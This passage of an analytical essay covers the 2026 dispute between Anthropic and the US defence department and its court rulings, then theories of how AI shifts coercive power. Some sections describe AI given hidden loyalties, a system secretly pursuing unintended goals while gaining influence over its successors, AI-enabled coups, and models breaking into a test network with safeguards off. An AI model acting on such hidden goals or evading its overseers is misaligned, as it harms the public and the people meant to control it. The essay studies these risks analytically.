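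Amodei refused in public on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### Two posts and a four-page memo

The next afternoon President Trump posted on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, with six months for departments that needed longer. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

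On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here".

Agencies acted before the formal paperwork was done. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, and the federal personnel office cut off Claude on the day of the posts. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, "Per POTUS". One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

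The government's lawyers later conceded that no law let Hegseth ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Contractors still could not safely ignore him, because the department can quietly choose another bidder next time. On Nozick's account, the government coerced any company that dropped Claude to protect its own contracts, but not Anthropic, because Anthropic never gave in.

### Six months in two courts

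Hegseth had made his finding under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It sued in Lin's court in San Francisco over the posts and over the designation under section 3252, a 2010 law. It challenged a parallel finding under section 4713, a 2018 law, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can review decisions under that law.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
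|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Both | Anthropic filed its two cases |
| 26 March | San Francisco | Lin blocked the two posts and the designation under the 2010 law while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refused to suspend the finding under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The same three judges ruled 2–1 for the government |
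| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit declined to stay the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk." The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the order, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the passage on financial harm.

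Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and she said the department was free to choose another supplier. She also found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked authority from Congress or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Truman had lost the steel case on the same argument.

Axios expected the government to appeal against the judge's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The petition in Washington was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak support for a forecast unless we know how many similar rulings the full court left alone.

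### How the courts could disagree

The 2010 and 2018 laws use different words, as Anthropic (2026) stressed in its D.C. Circuit brief, which described them as separate authorities. The courts also reviewed different measures.

| | San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply-chain risk | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
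| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the designation | Exclusion from the department's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a hearing | Before the measures | Promptly afterwards was enough |

Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that hostile suppliers would hide malicious code in military equipment. Lin thought the law covered covert acts, so a company couldn't become an "adversary" by openly arguing over a contract. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person, not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

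In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the government had ample reason to see such a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

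Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own statements point to other kinds of threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

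The disagreement is therefore smaller than it seems. Someone could accept both results and conclude that the department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those its contractors run, but may not forbid an aircraft maker from using Claude in its accounting office.

The courts considered the same events when they judged the government's motive, but they disagreed about it. The government fairly pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years and got into trouble only when it refused the clause. But Anthropic had kept its two limits for about two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance. Nobody recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute was in the newspapers. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had gone up. The government's lawyers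 also told Lin that the department feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said, which implies that signing would not have removed the danger.

On this evidence, Lin's explanation fits the two posts and the boycott much better than the majority's. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower decision to exclude Claude from military systems, though the department could have achieved most of that by buying from someone else. The department's lawyers answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem.

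Politics may also have mattered. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and Biden appointed Lin. But another Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

### How much control Anthropic had

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Lin's findings make that accusation hard to believe for the model already in use. She wrote that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically.

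Once the department or its main contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what officers type into it. If an officer used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak. It could then sue for breach of contract in the government's own courts. Delegated coercion is weakest in this situation, because the government would have to enforce a promise that it had broken.

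In his memo, Michael had instead assumed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a battle. He repeated this in a sworn statement on 17 March. In another statement a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They now feared that Anthropic would train a future model to misbehave in secret.

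That fear is harder to dismiss. Anthropic trains every model to follow certain principles, and a customer can't identify them by inspecting the finished product. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority. The department does test each new model on its intended tasks, and it decides when to install one. Lin therefore thought Anthropic was no riskier than any other AI supplier. The government conceded this about the technology, and its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

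The refusals Katsas mentioned are also weaker evidence than they sound. The one the government cited most often to Lin occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Courthouse News reported that a judge asked at the May hearing why Anthropic could not build its limit on autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said this was not yet possible because Claude would have to know whether a human was involved in the decision.

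A company can't veto autonomous weapons if it can't make its model refuse to run them. It has more influence over models it has not yet trained, and that influence will grow if testing fails to keep up with what a company can hide in a model through training.

### A customer or a sovereign

Lin also found that the government had used its power as a sovereign and not as a customer. American courts give agencies some freedom to consider a contractor's speech when they end or refuse a contract, since a customer needs contractors it can rely on. Judges weigh that need against the contractor's right to speak. Lin held that this test did not apply because Hegseth's boycott extended to private companies' dealings with one another and the public denunciations were meant to deter other AI companies and contractors. She added that the government would have lost even under this more lenient test.

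The amounts of money support her distinction. Losing the $200 million agreement would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year, and the company had no right to a renewal. Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". That is at least twenty times the yearly loss from the agreement, though Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses.

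Declining to renew a contract withdraws an offer, but the boycott and the government-wide ban were threats under either baseline from Nozick's example. They left Anthropic worse off than it would have been if the department had only switched suppliers, and they took away its right to compete for federal work on the same terms as everyone else.

### Who should decide what an army does with AI

Even if Hegseth exaggerated Anthropic's control, the general worry behind his accusation is reasonable, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over Anthropic's chief executive. The technology analyst Ben Thompson and the economics writer Noah Smith both argued that a state can't let a private company decide how its armed forces use such a powerful technology. Their argument is consistent with Weber's definition of the state as the body that holds a monopoly on the legitimate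 use of force.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) raised a practical objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation, and he had assured the department that this included the disputed one overseas.

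Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, while Thayer was the only outsider to file one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The filings show who felt threatened, but they don't settle the legal question.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, joined one of these briefs along with the Foundation for American Innovation. He accepted that the department could cancel its contract, but not that it could try to ruin a company for declining its terms. Civil-liberties groups supported Anthropic in the ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion* (2026) in Washington and in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in San Francisco. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National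 Security Claims*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for making flimsy security claims against a business and attacking it on social media.

Other technology companies had a more direct interest. The Industry Trade Associations (2026) backed Anthropic in court, and their members told Lin that they feared similar treatment without findings or a hearing. After the government won in Washington, CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors unsure where they stood. Anthropic made the same complaint more strongly in its rehearing petition, arguing that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even when nobody has shown a bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's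 *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to sell to it, and Ball accepts that the government may buy from someone else. They disagree about whether a supplier may sell to the military and keep some conditions, and about what the government may do to a supplier that won't give up those conditions.

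The answer should depend partly on whether the military has alternatives. If only one company could supply a model good enough for air defence, its conditions would constrain the army much as Musk's decision about Starlink constrained Ukraine, and the argument about vetoes would be strong. That argument was weak in February 2026. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

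### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it first offered only for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive restricting foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, including Americans.

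Anthropic most likely switched the models off for everyone because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals. An AI company can usually see roughly where a customer is connecting from and who pays the bill, but not what passport the customer holds. A French engineer who lives in Seattle is a foreign national, and a hospital's account may serve staff from thirty countries. Checking every user would take weeks, and until then a full shutdown was the only sure way to obey.

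Access began to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* reports the company's statement that the government had lifted the restrictions. So officials reversed course without a judge overruling them.

In February the government wanted Anthropic to supply Claude on new terms, and nine months later it still had not obtained them. It had more success in June, when it wanted the company to stop doing something and got more than it had asked for. Older clashes, such as the seizure of Montgomery Ward, followed the same pattern. The February and June episodes also fit Schubert's prediction that the US government would intervene once it saw AI as a security matter.

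### Power on each side

| | February measures | June directive | Anthropic's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst sanction | Loss of federal and defence-related business, perhaps billions of dollars in a year | Probably fines or prison, as for other export offences | The military loses Claude |
| Cost of exit | Leaving the United States | Leaving the United States | Moving to another supplier, for which Trump allowed six months |
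| People within reach | Every agency and every company that sells to the military | Every user of two models | One customer |
| Force behind the threat | The state's own | The state's own | None, except through the courts |
| Who can overrule it | Federal judges and Congress | Federal judges and Congress | Federal judges; in effect, any rival supplier |

The government comes out ahead in every row. Emigrating would barely help Anthropic, since it would still need American chips and customers.

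Anthropic had its chance in the bottom row. Lin commands no soldiers, yet by August the government had been complying with her injunction for more than five months. The injunction was an important limit on Trump and Hegseth, but it depended on the government's willingness to obey its own courts. It also covered only part of what they had done, and the D.C. Circuit let the exclusion under the 2018 law stand throughout.

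### One company in one country

A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, and this one is evidence against two: that governments no longer have power over the leading AI companies, and that no AI company can refuse the US military. The evidence against the first is what happened in June, and the evidence against the second is that Anthropic was still refusing in the autumn. But we can't infer from one company how often such refusals succeed, or what a typical company would do.

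Anthropic is a fairly unusual company. It told the court that giving up its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its business was also growing fast. The government's lawyers cited reports of rising revenue in April and June as a sign that the designation had done no harm, but Lin discounted this because her injunction was already protecting the company. A small supplier with one big military customer could hardly have afforded two lawsuits, whatever it believed. Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use, and companies that accepted the clause left no court records to study.

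The country matters at least as much. Ant had no judge to turn to when Chinese regulators stopped its share sale. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, thinks the fight could not have taken this shape in Europe either. The US evidence may soon change. If the full D.C. Circuit overturns the September ruling, the defence secretary will have much less freedom to exclude a supplier for insisting on its own terms. If the ruling stands, the heads of other agencies can also use the 2018 law, which gives them the same power.

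It would help to know how the department treats a company that quietly refuses the same clause. If the department just bought from someone else, that would support Lin's view that Anthropic's public criticism led to its punishment. If the department labeled that company a supply-chain risk too, the D.C. Circuit's majority would look right about the motive, and refusing would be dangerous for any supplier.

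## How AI could change who is able to coerce

Governments and companies have always coerced through people, who can stall, resign or refuse. In 1945 the US Army could occupy Montgomery Ward's offices, but its officers still needed help from managers who had orders not to give it. AI can now do some of the work of coercion, and writers disagree about who will gain if it does most of it. Some expect rulers to need fewer willing helpers, some expect companies to gain powers that only states had, and others expect states to break up. These forecasts partly concern machines that nobody has built, so the best way to judge them is to examine their assumptions and similar past cases.

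### People who can refuse

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days. Watching a population also takes many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, one for every 180 inhabitants.

Anyone who seizes power illegally, including an elected leader who refuses to leave, has so far needed many others to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would mainly need control of the systems. The report describes three dangers. Someone could build AI systems to obey one leader instead of the law. A developer could give a system a hidden loyalty, and an army might then adopt the system without knowing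 about that loyalty. A small group could also have sole access to AI far more advanced than anyone else's. The leader might be a president, a general or the head of an AI company.

The fewer people a coup needs, the more likely it is that none of them will refuse. Suppose each person refuses with a probability of 1%, whatever the others do. If the coup needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the tasks and the coup needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82%.

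But people don't decide independently. Soldiers hear the same rumours, fear the same punishments and watch one another. Suppose instead that nine times out of ten everyone obeys, because the order seems lawful or disobedience seems too dangerous. The tenth time, public anger is so great that each person has a 10% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the results are very different because the refusals happen together.

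| People needed | Chance that nobody refuses, if each decides alone | Chance that nobody refuses, if refusals come together |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 91% |

In the last column, cutting the number of people from 1,000 to 20 makes almost no difference. The truth is probably between the two columns, so the simple calculation exaggerates how much protection large numbers give.

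It also assumes that one refusal is enough. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the same army into the city. If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of refusing, about ten will refuse, and a commander can usually replace ten. Refusals stop a coup when they spread, or when they come from a unit that nobody can replace in time.

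This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because refusal is unlikely to spread much among 20 people whom a leader has picked for their loyalty. Rulers already try to guard against refusal without AI, and AI could make it much cheaper to do so. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy, for example, has long recruited police from Pakistan and other countries, and in 2011 it used its security forces against protesters who were mostly Shia.

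AI could also make refusals more widespread. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so how well its developer has trained it to refuse unlawful orders could determine whether it refuses or obeys them in every barracks at once. It therefore matters a great deal who decides what the model will refuse. The D.C. Circuit's majority counted Claude's refusals of government requests as evidence that Anthropic was a risky supplier. A government that agrees will want models that refuse less, unless the law limits what it may order.

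A leader who replaces soldiers with AI also loses the people who could have restrained the AI if its training had gone wrong. Even a selfish leader therefore has a reason to be cautious, though one who is about to lose power anyway may ignore it.

The check will probably weaken at different times for different tasks. Models can already read intercepted messages, so a secret police force like the Stasi would now need far fewer clerks. It still takes people to pull a protester into a van, or to repair and arm drones.

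### When the treasury doesn't need workers

Citizens can also bargain with their rulers because their taxes fund the government. More than four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls. The kings Tilly describes conceded rights partly because they needed their subjects' money, and Olson's settled bandit protects people because he lives off what they produce.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) asks what happens when economies, cultures and states no longer need human workers. It argues that these systems serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human workers, which keeps them from drifting too far from what people want, even when nobody is trying to steer. The second influence is easy to overlook because no society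 has ever been without it.

People could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Parents and employers stop paying for skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes people even less useful. The firms that profit can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to weaken the laws and attitudes that might have slowed them down. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay comfortable while losing influence over the economy. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford to live.

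Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar idea the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" that economists see in some oil-rich countries. In their view, powerful institutions invest in ordinary people because doing so is profitable or because those people could remove them from power. AI that replaces workers would weaken both reasons.

Suppose a training course costs the government 10,000 dollars and raises a worker's lifetime earnings by 50,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets 15,000 back, so even a minister who cares only about revenue will pay for it. If competition from AI cuts the increase in earnings to 10,000, the treasury gets back only 3,000, a loss of 7,000. The minister may still fund the course because voters want it, but no longer to raise revenue.

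Oil states are the closest thing to a test, and researchers disagree about what they show. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil differ from others in lasting ways. The Gulf monarchies, for example, weren't democracies before they found oil. When Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, they found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more autocratic.

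Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect changed in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies took much of the profit. Afterwards, oil did make a move to democracy less likely. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. A government that taxes AI companies heavily might stop needing its citizens, but one that fails to tax them will be short of money and may depend on the companies instead.

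Rulers who don't need taxes can still provide well for their citizens, but it's hard for citizens whom the state doesn't need to insist on it. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state, which also pays for their health care, but in 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. Oil made Equatorial Guinea one of Africa's richest countries per person, but most of its people stayed poor, and the same man has been president since 1979. Even voters can lose out. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half because the state was short of money.

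The intelligence curse requires human work to lose most of its value, which is the assumption most open to doubt. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national output for over a century, through electrification and computerisation. They argue that AI may be different because earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, whereas AI may do the new tasks better too. This is plausible, but if it is right, labour's share of output should fall a long way, which economists will be able to measure.

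Retired people are also difficult for the theory to explain, because they do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote in large numbers. One could reply that workers want pensioners treated well because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody was economically useful, so neither pensioners nor Norwegians show what would happen in one. The theory seems to explain well how incentives would change, but it gives much weaker grounds for predicting that voters would fail to respond.

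### Models that stay inside the company

Companies might gain power before governments do, because they are the first to have each new model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define *internal deployment* as a company making an AI system available only within its own organisation. They expect companies to deploy their strongest systems internally first, because these systems can do the work of AI researchers, their scarcest and most expensive employees. Better research then produces better systems, so the leading company may pull further ahead. It may also stop selling its best models so that rivals learn less about them. Stix and colleagues fear that a company could gain a great deal of power this way without outsiders noticing, and that this could eventually disrupt democratic government. They admit that very little public information exists on internal deployment.

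Such a capability is easiest to measure in computer hacking. Until recently, breaking into a well-defended network took a skilled team, and the best teams mostly worked for intelligence agencies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can do it. Its hardest test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave each model a starting computer and the goal of gaining administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the outcome for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the run counts and costs.

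| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier simulated networks. In April the best model had only just managed to get through a small, weakly defended network.

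*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No person or AI was watching the network and responding to the attack, and one of Windows' own protections was off for technical reasons. A wrongly configured router also let the models skip part of the intended route. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into a bank whose security staff were monitoring its network and responding to attacks.

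Another evaluator, Irregular, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6.2 Astra received that rating at its launch in November. AISI had tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November, before the public could use it. OpenAI therefore had the capability before the public did, and it could run the model without the safeguards that customers get.

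That is not yet coercive power. Breaking into a network is spying or sabotage, and it becomes coercion when the intruder demands something. Criminals do this regularly. In 2021 a gang locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US East Coast, and the company paid about 4.4 million dollars. The gang could make its threat because the police couldn't easily reach its members. A government would know where to find a company that tried the same thing against it, and the company's thousands of employees would not want to go to prison.

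### What a government can still reach

An AI company's most important property, its data centres, is also hard to hide, because a large data centre needs a power supply big enough for a city and tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. The people who run the company have homes and bank accounts. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, argues that a government with authority over the place where a company's staff and leaders live could control the company if it really wanted to. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can.

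The essay suggests that formal nationalisation is unlikely. It describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each company and politely ask to follow its progress, with the option of using export law if a company refuses. Later, if AI seemed decisive for national security, the government could take partial or complete control. The essay disclaims expertise in law and government, and its list of applicable laws came partly from AI chatbots. But the argument has held up well. In June 2026 the US government used export controls on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched the models off.

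Officials have to know what there is to control, though, so secrecy about internal models matters most here. A government won't send anyone to a data centre if it thinks the model inside is only slightly better than the one on sale. The essay concedes that a company might escape control if its AI improved very fast, and that a clever leader might appear to comply while hiding progress. It considers both strategies dead ends because they would have to work against a whole government determined to take control. That seems right as long as hundreds of people know about the project, because any of them could tell the government. If AI does most of the research and only 20 people know, the secret is easier to keep, much as a coup is easier to carry out when it needs fewer people.

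Even if a government discovers such a model, it may prefer to share the model rather than stop the company. The company would then be safer from the state, and the state's leaders would have the sort of exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

### Playing it out

Researchers have also explored these confrontations in role-playing games. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choosing policies and research projects while a facilitator works out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held over four years. Players found it hard to reconcile the interests of companies and governments. They often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Players acting as governments sometimes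 take control of the companies, as Schubert would expect.

Such games provide little evidence about who would win. If a government takes over a company by rolling three or more on a six-sided die, it will succeed in about two-thirds of attempts however many games people play, because the designers chose those odds. A facilitator who judges each attempt from experience adds some realism, but also adds their own beliefs. Players tend to be interested in AI policy and may be quicker than a real cabinet to see AI as a security threat. They also don't risk losing their jobs or going to prison. A game might leave out litigation or cover it in one minute, whereas Truman's seizure of the steel mills failed after 55 days of it.

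The games are better at showing players options they had overlooked. For example, an official who had to decide in a game, with ten minutes left, whether to take over a company may go back to work and ask which law would allow it.

### Hammond's shrinking state

The economist Samuel Hammond expects a different result from all of these. In his *AI and Leviathan* essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, he argues that the size of a state depends on how hard it is to monitor people and bargain with them. In his example, factories and their neighbours could in principle negotiate over air pollution, but so many people are involved that it is easier for a government to tax the smoke. If AI makes monitoring and bargaining very easy, private bodies may be able to do much of what only governments could do before.

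The evidence Hammond cites seems at first to count against his view. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso found that as railways and the telegraph spread across the United States in the nineteenth century, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. Hammond answers that the Constitution will stop the American government from using the most intrusive AI, whereas private bodies face fewer limits. If AI could detect lies reliably, an accused person could still refuse to take the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a worker's face. The existing law against compulsory lie detector tests would then be almost impossible to enforce.

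He then sketches a future in which the government adapts too slowly, decade by decade:

- By the early 2030s, Congress regulates the leading AI companies but cannot pass radical reforms.
- By the mid-2030s, AI accountants hide income so well that tax audits collapse, and lawsuits written by AI overwhelm the courts. People take their disputes to private AI judges.
- By the late 2030s, neighbourhoods run their own drones and cameras, and the federal government mostly hands out contracts.
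- After 2040, many cities become company towns with checkpoints, and people who can't afford private guards rarely leave them except to travel to another secure area.

Two of the present-day examples in the Foundation for American Innovation essay are weaker than they look. The essay uses airports to illustrate the advantages of leaving security to private landlords, but federal officers search the passengers at most American airports. It uses ride-hailing apps to show private companies replacing a city regulator, since taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. But the city can still make the apps follow its rules. Its taxi commission licenses their drivers, and the city capped the number of cars in 2018 and then set minimum pay.

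It's too early to test most of the forecasts, but Hammond expected a worldwide rush to nationalise computing infrastructure before 2028. So far, governments have mostly left data centres in private hands and controlled who may buy the chips. Those controls suggest that states are not retreating.

Hammond acknowledges the main objection to his forecast, which is that a government that recognises AI as a threat to its authority will be tempted to clamp down, as China did when it saw the internet help to topple Arab governments in 2011. He expects the 2040s to include police states, failed states and a few open societies with very capable digital governments. Strong states use AI to conquer failed neighbours in this forecast, so even he doesn't expect private bodies to replace the state everywhere. Such replacement seems most plausible in countries whose governments already struggle to collect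 taxes and enforce court orders. In Medellín, where gangs settle debts and punish thieves within reach of a police station, AI might help either the gangs or the state.

### Could an AI system coerce on its own?

Everyone discussed so far assumes that some person or institution directs the AI. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) think this assumption is already out of date for some advanced systems. They propose treating these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their model is the corporation, which lawyers treat as an actor because of what it does and its position in society, without believing that it has feelings. AI systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan could be treated the same way.

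In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a German credit agency's automated score can itself count as a decision about a person if lenders rely on it heavily enough. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee sign off on the result.

But an AI system can shape decisions without holding coercive power. A bank's loan model can ruin someone's plans, but the bank can replace the model, and a court can order it to do so. We can apply the same test here as for Microsoft and Starlink, by asking what would happen if the system did the opposite. If the bank would correct it, the power belongs to the bank and to the courts that enforce its contracts. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are more persuasive about responsibility, which can get lost when nobody in the bank can explain a refusal.

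An AI system would itself hold coercive power if it could threaten people and carry out the threat while its owner was trying to stop it. Stix and colleagues describe how this might begin inside a company. The company might assign AI research to a system that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and the work would give the system access to computers and influence over the training of its successors. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a similar outcome is possible without deception, because people might hand over so many decisions to AI that they couldn't take them back without wrecking the economy.

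Switching off an AI system that runs a country's payments or air defence would hurt the people who gave the order. This would give the system something like the structural power of a large employer in a small town, even if it had never threatened anyone. The usual reply, that someone can always turn off the power, works for one system in one building but is less convincing here.

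## What makes rules for AI companies enforceable

For now, companies own the leading AI systems and can switch them off, so governments mostly aim their rules at companies. A rule is enforceable only if the government knows what the company is doing, the company would lose more than it gains by breaking the rule, and it can't escape the rule by leaving the jurisdiction.

A law might require AI companies to test whether each new model can help make biological weapons before letting their own staff use it. A company could skip the test secretly if only 20 researchers knew the model existed. It could skip it openly if the fine were smaller than the profit from finishing a month before a rival. Or it could do the work in a country without such a law.

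### What a 3% fine deters

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 caps fines for makers of general-purpose models at 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. (The cap is 7% for companies that put AI to a banned use, such as ranking citizens by their social behaviour.) These makers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

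For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, a fine of 3% of turnover is 1.2 billion. If the company has a 25% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 300 million. A company that cares only about money will therefore break the rule whenever doing so is worth more than that.

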